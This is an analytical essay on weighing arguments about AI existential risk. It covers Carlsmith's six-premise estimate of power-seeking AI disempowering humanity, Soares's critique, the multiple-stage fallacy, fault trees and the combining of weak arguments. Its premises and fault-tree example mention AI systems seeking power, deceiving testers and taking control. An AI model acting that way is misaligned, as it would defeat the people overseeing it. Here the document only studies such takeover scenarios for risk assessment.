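In the team's September 2026 revision, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about whether AI threatens human existence, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion. They first checked whether the same person could consistently hold both conclusions. In 7,526 pairs they found that nobody could, and in 7,477 of those they identified the premises that clashed. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

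One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. The models found seven clashes between them, three of which are roots: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, such as whether better AI is automatically safer, all follow from the disagreement about gradual progress.

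Across all the pairs, causal premises made up 28.6% of all premises but 40.1% of the root disagreements. Differences over values played little part. If that is right, research could settle more of this dispute than moral argument could.

There are reasons to be cautious about the finding. Truong and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models identified the sources of a conflict nearly as well as people did, but attributed conflicts to beliefs about causes too often. The same bias would inflate the main result here. Speakers also left over 90% of their moral premises unstated, according to the 2025 version, so the models had to supply them. If a model supplies "human extinction is bad" for both sides, it will find no disagreement about values, even if the speakers disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence, because each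 argument appears in many of them. In the 2025 version, 1,118 pairs came from just 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions. The revised version allows for this by resampling whole conclusions instead of treating every pair as separate evidence.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments against summaries of the interviews and accepted 196 without reservation. But they had already criticised an earlier attempt on the same summaries, so the method may do worse on other material. This check also did not cover whether the models sorted the disagreements correctly.

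The podcast guests also mostly discussed the danger rather than what to do about it. Someone can be very pessimistic and still accept a main premise of the case against slowing down. In the 2025 version, for example, Yampolskiy's argument includes the claims that a pause is necessary and that global incentives make one infeasible.

### Does mapping improve reasoning?

Most of the evidence on argument mapping comes from students. Tim van Gelder, a philosopher, developed the Melbourne course and its mapping software, and his students improved much more on a critical-thinking test than students elsewhere. Twardy and his colleagues at Monash University were sceptical, and he took over the lectures partly to find out whether van Gelder's enthusiasm had caused the gains. Twardy's class of about 135 improved by 0.72 standard deviations in one semester, enough to move a middling student ahead of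 about three-quarters of the original class. The gain was about 0.8 under van Gelder, and first-year students would normally gain about 0.17 in a semester. Van Gelder's enthusiasm therefore explains little of the result, but Twardy had no control group.

Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies, many of them unpublished, that tested students before and after an argument-mapping course. The average gain in critical thinking was about 0.7 standard deviations, and 0.85 in the 15 studies where students did the most mapping. A semester at university produces a gain of about 0.11 by itself, and critical-thinking courses in general produce about 0.34. Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a mapping course or an ordinary one.

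*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar on argument mapping with 56 who didn't, many of whom had wanted a place. On logical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on average and the others by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A grader who didn't know which group the writers belonged to also scored essays by 15 seminar students well above 44 essays from a lecture course.

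This is better evidence, because the study had a comparison group and a more reliable test than the one used at Melbourne. In other studies, students who took both tests gained only a third as much on the law school questions. But Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students at random, and the seminar also included 5.5 hours a week of problem sets, group work and detailed feedback. The comparison students didn't take an equally intensive course without diagrams, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the maps.

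Research on critical-thinking courses of all kinds suggests that weak study designs somewhat exaggerate the benefits. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a large 2015 meta-analysis, which found an average effect of 0.39 in studies that tested one group before and after the course, 0.33 in those with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in true experiments. If mapping studies are inflated in the same proportion, van Gelder's 0.7 would shrink to a little over 0.5, which would still be a worthwhile gain.

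Professional analysts are closer to the people who decide AI policy. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme that built software for groups of analysts who reason together. One of its platforms was SWARM. Users post draft reports, comment on them and rate them, and the highest-rated draft becomes the group's answer, according to the blog Eight to Late (2020). *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, by van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, compared reports from the platform with ones the analysts wrote by their usual methods. But SWARM doesn't require any particular method of analysis, so the comparison tests organised teamwork and provides little evidence about maps.

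It is reasonable to believe that a good mapping course makes students better at analysing arguments, but none of these studies shows that mapping the arguments about an AI decision leads to a better decision.

### Objections to maps

Maps take a long time to make. Carlsmith spent months on his model, and a three-hour session of the Princeton seminar covered only three or four passages. A government that must respond to a new model within weeks could not map everything written about it. Language models can now do much of the drawing. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which one AI agent maps what a person writes, another asks questions about gaps in it, and a third merges everyone's maps. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system helps. If people learn mainly by working out the structure themselves, as the Princeton teachers believed,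 an automatic map may save time but lose much of the benefit.

A plain map also doesn't show how much each reason matters. A trivial reason gets the same size box as a decisive one, so a side with ten trivial reasons looks stronger than a side with one decisive reason. Some programs let users draw thicker lines for stronger reasons, but it is hard to say what twice the thickness means. Probabilities are clearer, but someone has to justify each one.

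The most serious objection is that a map can make a weak case look orderly. Suppose someone argues that slowing AI would end all wars, and that we should do whatever would end all wars, so we should slow AI. This argument satisfies both of Thomason's rules and would make a tidy diagram, but its first premise is absurd. Van Gelder gives a less extreme example. He maps the argument that mapping builds critical thinking because reasoning is complex, pictures help people cope with complexity, and maps picture reasoning. Each claim is plausible, but he warns that doctors believed for centuries that they could see the benefits of bleeding their patients. A mapmaker can guard against this by marking every claim that nobody has checked. On the map of the slowing question, the premises about extra time and about rivals would both need that mark.

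## Testing a strong argument premise by premise

The worry that a pause would hand the lead to a rival state depends on at least four claims: that China would carry on at full speed while the United States paused, that it would overtake the United States before the pause ended, that it would stay ahead long enough to build powerful AI first, and that the result would be much worse than if nobody had paused. Suppose, for illustration, that these claims have probabilities of 80%, 50%, 60% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. None is far-fetched, but the chance that all four are true is only 19%.

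That figure comes from multiplying the steps. For a chain of three claims the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

We judge each step assuming all the earlier ones came true. The 50% above is therefore the chance that China overtakes the United States if it continues at full speed during an American pause. The combined probability of 19% doesn't refute the argument, because a one-in-five chance of something terrible may be reason enough not to pause. But anyone who felt sure of the conclusion because each step seemed likely was overconfident.

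### Hanson's ten steps

Robin Hanson preferred many weak arguments to a single chain of premises, but he used a chain to estimate whether cryonics would work. Cryonics companies freeze people when doctors can no longer save them, in the hope that a later civilisation can revive them. In 2009 Hanson listed ten things that all had to be true for this to work. For example, civilisation had to survive and keep advancing, the company and its successors had to keep him frozen, and somebody had to be willing to pay for his revival. The spreadsheet *Cryonics Probabilties* records his estimates as 80% for each of nine steps and 50% for the claim that brain science will have workable models of the relevant cells. Multiplying them gives 6.7%, or about 1 in 15.

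If each of the ten steps were given 80%, the combined probability would be about 11%, and at 50% each it would be about 0.1%. So two people who differ by 30 percentage points on each step end up with totals that differ by more than a factor of 100.

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky uses Hanson's estimate as a warning. If one of the ten steps deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked a condition that unlikely, his total would be far too high. Replacing one of the 80% probabilities with 1 in 100,000 cuts the total to less than one in a million. Being too pessimistic about a single step changes the total far less, because no probability can exceed 100%. Raising one step from 80% to certainty only lifts the total from 6.7% to 8.4%.

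Writing out the steps also shows which of them deserves more research. Jeff Kaufman listed about two dozen things that could go wrong with cryonics, and *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* compares his answers with those of five other people. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 65% down to Kaufman's 1 in 1,500. He differed most from the others on whether the present freezing process preserves enough of the brain. He put the chance of failure at that step at 95%, while the next most pessimistic person overall put it at 33%. If Kaufman had accepted 33%, his total would have risen to about 1 in 110. He had been more hopeful until he read one online comment on the subject, so his total was not very robust.

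Reassuring arguments can also be chains of claims. Some AI companies now write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) states that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. If a safety case needs 20 claims to be true, each must be about 99.95% likely for the whole case to reach 99%.

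### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of premises about AI risk is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems will take power from people by 2070 and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He considers only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power.

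| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
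| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth premise, that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage, might sound improbable without the premises before it. Carlsmith gives it 65% because, if the second and third premises are true, companies will be tempted to use systems that will misbehave. He doesn't go higher partly because he expects smaller failures would warn people first. He is less sure of the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of ending human control.

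Carlsmith asks readers not to take the total too seriously. When he entered low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes are enough to do that. If the first five premises rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, for example, the total would double. (These are illustrative numbers, and not Carlsmith's.)

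He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, which suggests that the low number didn't come merely from using many steps. But he didn't think this check was worth much, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised it as clear and well-reasoned in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, but his own overall probability was above 77%. He reached it by assigning 85%, 95% and 95% to three premises that roughly match Carlsmith's short version. These numbers are 1.3, 2.7 and almost five times Carlsmith's, so the two disagree most about the third premise, which is that misaligned systems already in use would go on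 to cause a catastrophe. Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings. He also thought that few failures would be both large enough to alarm everyone and small enough to correct.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also worried that dividing the risk into stages had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him about a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

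According to Yudkowsky, multi-stage forecasts go wrong in three ways. First, people judge the later stages without properly imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If Trump had won most of the early contests, for example, he would have to be a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and so would probably win the later ones too. Even people who know this adjust too little, because it is hard to imagine being that surprised. Second, people leave out other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. A reader of *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* pointed out that ten irrelevant conditions at 99% each would take about 10% off an estimate.

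Silver's case is weaker evidence than it looks. *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, and criticises only the 50% he gave each of the last two stages. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the market's 74% for the last two together, his forecast would have been 4.6%, more than twice as high but still low.

Hanson's later polls suggest that the effect can be much larger. In *Cryonics Chances* (2024), he asked people for the overall chance of a successful revival, and for the chance of each of eight steps towards it, given that all the earlier steps had gone right. Multiplying the typical answers for the steps gave a chance about 60 times smaller than the typical direct answer. The polls can't show which was nearer the truth, but people seem to have been too pessimistic about at least the first two steps, dying where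 a company can freeze you and being frozen well. They expected each to fail about 69% of the time, and Hanson says that real cryonics patients do far better.

Yudkowsky also called Kaufman's cryonics estimate a ridiculous example of the fallacy. But Kaufman had said in a footnote to *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* that each of his guesses was conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that Kaufman had probably still adjusted too little. If the early steps all went well, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become popular, which would improve the odds of almost every later step. Few people could make that adjustment correctly two dozen times. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled, however, that the best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

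Some people make the opposite mistake and don't multiply at all, so they think a long chain of independent events is much more likely than it is. Van Gelder, in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), suggests that conditional probabilities may help explain why. In ordinary life, success at one stage often makes success at the next more likely. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the fallacy is in the numbers people put into it, and a longer chain gives them more opportunities to get one wrong.

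### Many routes to disaster

Soares also objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which six things have to go wrong and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks that humanity survives only if many things go right, and that there are many routes to disaster. Another reviewer similarly thought that Carlsmith should have asked what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

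Carlsmith accepts part of this. He calls his total a lower bound, because AI could take power without all six premises being true. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that estimating the risk at 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought that was too confident.

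However, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a list of routes can mislead as badly as a list of steps. Suppose a writer thinks of ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a cautious-sounding 10%. The chance of at least one happening is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the correct probability for each route were 2%, the chance would be 18%. Someone who avoids assigning very low probabilities can therefore make almost anything look likely by adding routes.

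Engineers deal with both problems by using fault trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fault tree starts from a disaster and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. In an example with invented numbers, a disaster requires that a company puts a dangerous system into use AND that nobody stops it, and the chance that nobody stops it is 40%. The company might use the system because it deceived the testers, OR because a competitor was catching up, OR because managers overrated their safeguards. If each of these has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 49%. The risk of disaster is then about 20%, compared with 8% if deception were the only cause considered.

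But suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment turns out to be hard, and all three routes are open only if it does. If each route then has a 40% chance, its overall chance is still 20%, but the risk of disaster falls to about 16% because the routes now tend to occur together.

Carlsmith's premises already combine several routes in this way. For the third, he gives deception, competition and misplaced confidence as reasons companies might use dangerous systems. Soares is right that disaster can happen in many ways, but Carlsmith did not leave most of them out. The number of premises also explains little of their disagreement, since with three each, Carlsmith still arrives at 5% and Soares at 77%. They mainly disagree about how well people would cope with misaligned systems, which rearranging the premises can't settle.

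### When the argument itself is wrong

A chain can have sensible numbers at every step and still be wrong as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

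Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we still think the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure. Our one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is at the low end of an estimate that Ord and colleagues cite, which is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

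The flaw may be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. A physicist spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a disastrous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a small number means little, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater.

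The correction matters most for extreme estimates, because almost any flaw in the argument would make them less extreme. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Carlsmith's argument is badly flawed, and the risk in that case is 20% (both numbers are invented). His 5% estimate rises to 11%. The same correction lowers Soares's 77% to 54%. If the risk in the flawed case is only 1%, Carlsmith's estimate falls to 3.4%.

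The result then depends on the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest number to estimate. That estimate has to come from outside the argument, such as from expert opinion or the record of similar predictions. Some people prefer to limit how far any uncertain model can move a decision. A second, independent argument also helps. One safety study of the collider gave two arguments, both of which would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that, even if they didn't, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

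### A checklist

These four checks apply to any argument that looks strong. The examples use the chain about China from the start of the section.

1. **Missing steps.** Ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. The chain assumes that the United States would do nothing else to hold China back during a pause, although Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that it could.
2. **Conditional probabilities.** Before judging a step, imagine reading in the news that all the earlier ones have happened. If China had overtaken the United States, it would probably have more chips and better researchers than we now think, so it would be more likely to stay ahead. Raising that step from 60% to 80% raises the total from 19% to 26%. Then merge some steps and estimate again. If the total changes a lot, find out why.
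3. **Alternative routes.** Look for other ways to reach the same outcome, including ways that don't involve the policy. China might take the lead without any pause, for instance by stealing an American model. Only the extra risk that a pause creates counts against pausing.
4. **A flawed model.** Estimate the chance that the whole argument is mistaken, and how likely the outcome would be in that case. The chain about China assumes that whoever builds powerful AI first will control it. If nobody can control it, the identity of the winner matters much less, and a pause that both countries observed might be worth far more than the lead.

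## Adding up independent arguments

Few arguments about AI come through those checks undamaged, so a decision-maker usually has several imperfect ones to combine. The rule is the one that the man with the ladder used to judge whether his neighbour was at home, extended to any number of arguments:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior and posterior odds are the odds before and after anyone considers the arguments. Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one argument, and it is below 1 if the argument counts against the claim. As with the man's clues, the arguments must be conditionally independent.

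A weak argument with a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 60%. Six of them have a combined ratio of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which raises it from 50% to 92%. A single argument with a ratio of 10 raises it to 91%. This table shows how many equally weak arguments it takes to match one strong argument.

| Ratio of each weak argument | To match a ratio of 10 | To match a ratio of 100 | To match a ratio of 1,000 |
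|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25 | 49 | 73 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

If eight independent weak arguments, the most that Sinick had in mind, each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is only about 26. That is enough to outweigh a fairly strong argument but not a nearly conclusive one.

The same rule covers arguments on opposite sides. Suppose Ana, the civil servant, has five independent reasons to think that a two-year slowdown would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, each with a ratio of 1.5, and one independent reason to think that it wouldn't, which divides the odds by 8. (The numbers are invented.) Starting from even odds, she gets 1.5⁵ ÷ 8, or about 0.95, which is a probability of 49%. She would have ended at 11% if she had followed only the strongest argument, and at 88% if she had dismissed it because it was outnumbered five to one.

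The answer also depends on her starting probability. The six arguments that raise a claim from 50% to 92% would raise one that starts at 10% to only 56%.

A conclusion based on many weak arguments is also more sensitive to a consistent bias than one based on a single strong argument. Suppose someone overrates every argument by a quarter, so that the six ratios of 1.5 should have been 1.2. The correct answer is then 75% instead of 92%. For a single strong argument, the same bias turns a ratio of 8 into 10, and correcting it lowers the answer only from 91% to 89%. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel out. If three of the six ratios should have been 1.2 and the other three 1.8, the correct answer is 91%, almost the same as the original 92%.

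### Sinick's six arguments

Sinick claimed that, on average, choosing a quantitative degree raises a student's expected earnings. He wrote counterarguments to each of his six arguments to check that the arguments really were weak.

| Argument | Counterargument |
|---|---|
| The subjects whose graduates earn most, such as engineering and economics, are mostly quantitative | Abler or better-connected people may choose those subjects |
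| Finance and software pay well and need quantitative skills | School mathematics may be enough, and lower grades may keep students out of medicine and law |
| A quantitative degree tells employers that a graduate is intelligent | Graduates can show it in other ways, and lower grades send the opposite signal |
| Objective marking teaches students to test their beliefs, which makes them more capable in general | Earnings may depend more on social connections, which a heavy workload leaves less time to make |
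| Conventional wisdom supports the claim | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the correlation in the first argument |
| Sinick's clever friends enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, but he had never heard them attack this | They have time to attack only a few of the many beliefs they could |

Sinick then supposed that each argument had a 50% chance of being outweighed by its counterarguments, independently of the others. The chance that all six are outweighed is (½)⁶, or about 1.5%. A critic can therefore dismiss the whole case only if six largely unrelated objections all succeed.

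But 1.5% is the probability that all six arguments fail, not the probability that the claim is false. The claim may be true even if it loses all six arguments, and because each argument is weak, it may be false even if some survive. Suppose the claim starts at 50% and each surviving argument has a ratio of 2. With no survivors the claim stays at 50%, with one it rises to 67%, and with three, the most likely number, it rises to 89%. The average over all possible numbers of survivors, weighted by their probabilities, is 86%, so the claim has a 14% chance of being false, about nine times Sinick's 1.5%. If each survivor has a ratio of 3, the average is 93%.

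Sinick settled near 90% without calculating it. He was not more confident because the counterarguments were not fully independent. The worry about grades, for example, appears twice. He had also thought the claim more likely than not before he listed any arguments. Starting from even odds, six equally strong arguments reach 90% if each has a likelihood ratio of 1.44, which is enough to move a claim from 50% to 59% by itself. Each argument can therefore be fairly weak, so his figure is reasonable if the arguments overlap only a little.

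Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that probability theory doesn't inherently favour either approach. The formula supports this, since only the product of the ratios matters and six arguments can produce the same product as one. He thought both approaches have limits when people with finite time and memory use them, and he wanted better evidence before accepting that many weak arguments are reliably superior. He guessed that Sinick had noticed a local problem, because the online forum where Sinick posted had attracted people used to mathematics and philosophy, who tended to rely too much on single arguments. Sinick still believed that many weak arguments generally give better predictions about human affairs, though not about everything.

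Another participant suggested the age of the Earth as a case where many weak arguments proved better than one strong one. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that it was at most a few hundred million years old, and later reduced that to a few tens of millions. Many geologists thought this too short, based on rough evidence such as the thickness of sedimentary rock and the slowness of erosion. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. Most geologists' own estimates were also much too low, so they were right mainly to doubt his.

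### Leaky buckets

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether imperfect arguments can add up. Antony Flew, a leading atheist for most of his career, compared failed proofs of God's existence to leaky buckets, saying that if one doesn't hold water, ten won't either. Believers have since borrowed the image. Poole, in *The New Atheism*, accuses atheist writers of offering ten defective arguments as though together they should persuade.

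Richard Swinburne, a Christian philosopher, replied that ten leaky buckets can hold water if someone jams them together so that the solid parts of one cover the holes in the next. His case depends on two terms, which the blogger exapologist explains in *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism* (2007). A good C-inductive argument raises the probability of its conclusion, and a good P-inductive argument makes the conclusion more probable than not. In *The Existence of God* (1979), Swinburne examined six arguments for God's existence and one against. According to *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis*, he concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to make God's existence more probable than not, but that together they were.

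In *The Justification of Theism*, Swinburne (1991) compares this to a detective's reasoning. John's fingerprints are on a burgled safe, a witness saw him nearby at the time, and he has a lot of money hidden at home. Each clue might have an innocent explanation, but all three are what we would expect if John robbed the safe. A defender could say that Brown planted the fingerprints, Smith dressed up as John, and Robinson hid the money, without consulting each other. This story would explain the clues equally well, but it requires three people to do three unrelated things. If each act had a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. Sinick's critic faces a similar problem with six separate objections.

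Flew is right about some arguments. If a supposed proof contains a fallacy and its premises are no more likely to be true if God exists than if he doesn't, its likelihood ratio is 1, and ten ratios of 1 still multiply to 1. If one of the ten is a sound proof, the other nine are unnecessary. But an argument can fail as a proof and still be evidence, as John's fingerprints are, and the bucket image leaves out this possibility. Flew and Swinburne mainly need to settle whether each argument has a ratio above 1, and neither image helps with that.

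In Swinburne's method, a good C-inductive argument can have any ratio above 1, and six arguments with a ratio of 1.01 multiply to only 1.06. Without at least rough numbers, nobody can tell whether the arguments together make God's existence more than 50% probable. Gutenson argues that Swinburne's own arguments and methods support a stronger conclusion than Swinburne drew. exapologist holds that no single argument makes God's existence more probable than not, but accepts that the arguments combined might.

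The total also depends on how people describe the evidence. *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism* (2011) describes an error that the philosopher Paul Draper finds in several arguments for God. A writer cites a general fact that favours one side and ignores more specific facts about the same subject that favour the other. For example, the man with the ladder gave the car in his neighbour's drive a ratio of 4. If he then notices that the car has a flat tyre, he learns that it would probably be there even if she had gone out by train. The flat tyre might have a ratio of ¼, which cancels the original 4. Someone who lists six general facts but omits specific ones like the flat tyre can multiply the ratios correctly and still get a badly wrong total.

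### Do arguments accrue?

Researchers who build computer models of reasoning have had a similar dispute about "accrual", the idea that several arguments for a conclusion support it better than the best of them does alone. John Pollock, a philosopher who also wrote reasoning software, denied that arguments accrue in general. He held that a conclusion has only as much support as its strongest argument gives it.

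The obvious objection is that two witnesses are usually better than one. Pollock agreed that they are, but said this was because we know that witnesses usually speak independently. That knowledge lets us construct a single new argument from the fact that both said the same thing. In a community where people back up each other's stories only when the stories are invented, a second witness would make the first less believable. So we can't tell how strong two testimonies are together just from how strong each is alone.

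Henry Prakken, who works on computer models of legal argument, held that arguments can add up, but under restrictions. A combination can be weaker than the individual arguments in it. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but a runner may find rain on a hot day pleasant. Once we have judged reasons together, we can't also count them separately. If one turns out to be flawed, we have to remove it and judge the rest again.

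One argument about AI can weaken another argument for the same conclusion. An opponent of a pause might argue that China is close behind, and also that Chinese spies would use the pause to copy American models. But if spies can copy whatever American companies build, hurrying gives those companies little lead, so the two arguments together may be weaker than the first alone.

Pollock and Prakken disagree less than it seems. Both deny that the strengths of individual arguments are enough to determine their combined strength, and both allow two good witnesses to count for more than one. Conditional independence is the extra information that makes multiplication correct. When we have good reason to assume it, following only the strongest argument discards evidence. If the man with the ladder had done this, he would have stopped at 50% after seeing the car and ignored the lamp and the radio.

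### How people combine arguments

People often don't add arguments up when they should. One example is the "dilution effect" in judgments about other people. In a 1981 study by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants judged how likely various men were to be child abusers. A disturbing fact about a man influenced them less when it came with irrelevant ones, such as that he repaired cars in his spare time. Irrelevant facts have a ratio of 1, so they should not have affected the participants' judgments.

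Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), tested whether something similar happens with arguments. In four experiments, they randomly assigned people to read a strong argument for a project either alone or after three or four weaker ones. In one experiment, a politician said that a new railway route would save passengers 30 minutes. Some participants also read that the track would have fewer curves and the ride would be quieter and vibrate less. Everyone then rated the project on a five-point scale. The table orders the results by how strong people found the added arguments, also out of five. The last column gives the change in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings normally vary.

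| Project | Strength of the added arguments | Support with the strong argument alone | Support with the others added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health check, moderate arguments | 3.4 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.54 |
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.2 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.45 |
| Railway route | 2.8 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.33 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 2.3 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.39 |
| Health check, very weak arguments | 1.6 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |

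The added arguments helped when people rated them above the middle of the scale and hurt when people rated them below it. The very weak arguments for the health check included a free video about cholesterol and a break from daily routine. Obermaier and Koch call the harmful cases averaging and the helpful ones adding. But a person who simply averaged would lose confidence whenever a new argument was weaker than the first, and the moderate arguments helped despite being clearly weaker than the strong one. The results seem to fit better with the idea that people treat a poor argument as a point against the project.

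The experiments had only 118 to 172 usable participants each, and the last two relied heavily on students. The weak arguments always came first. Most participants probably cared little about the projects and might react differently to arguments about a decision that matters to them.

Earlier studies found that more arguments usually persuade people more, with exceptions. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes one in which mock jurors read one, four or seven arguments from each side. The more arguments the prosecution gave, the guiltier the jurors thought the defendant was, and more arguments from the defence had the opposite effect. In another, students read three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Nine arguments persuaded students with little stake in the policy more than three did, even if the arguments were weak. Students with more at stake read more carefully,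 and nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

Catapano and two colleagues then ran three experiments of their own. In one, 374 people read either one or ten favourable reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. The ten reviews made the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased. These effects cancelled out, and people were no keener to try the restaurant. A third experiment, with 969 people, found that both effects began with the second review. People's reaction may be reasonable, because ten reviews by one person all depend on that person's taste and honesty, so they are worth far less than reviews by ten strangers.

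### When a weak argument counts against a claim

A weak argument with a ratio above 1 can't make its conclusion less likely, but a speaker's choice to use it can. As one of Sinick's readers pointed out, a speaker with a better argument would probably have used that instead.

Suppose a company's chief lobbyist has spent a year looking for evidence that a 60-day waiting period for new AI models would damage national security. Again using invented numbers, suppose she had a 70% chance of finding a strong argument if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A senator asks for her best argument, and she offers a weak one. The chance that she would have only a weak argument to offer was 30% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, a ratio of 0.375. If the senator initially thought the claim was 50% likely to be true, he should now think it is 27% likely. A strong argument would have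 raised his estimate to 78%.

A reader of Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* objected to this kind of reasoning in 2019. He wrote that a very strong argument is still very strong even if we expected a stronger one, so it gives us no reason to revise our view. Whether he is right depends on what our view already takes into account. If the senator's estimate was 78% because he trusted the lobbyist and assumed she had a strong argument, a disappointing one should lower it. If he had never heard of her and assumed nothing about her argument, a strong one should raise his estimate, even if somebody had promised him a stronger one.

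The inference also holds only if the speaker has searched thoroughly and is free to use the best argument. An intelligence official whose best evidence is classified may have to make a weaker case in public. A campaigner may choose a simple argument over a better one that takes an hour to explain. In the online post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a writer called Ronny worries that if concern about AI risk becomes a mass movement, the average quality of the arguments for it will fall. Its opponents may then seem more reasonable, even if the best arguments for concern are very good.

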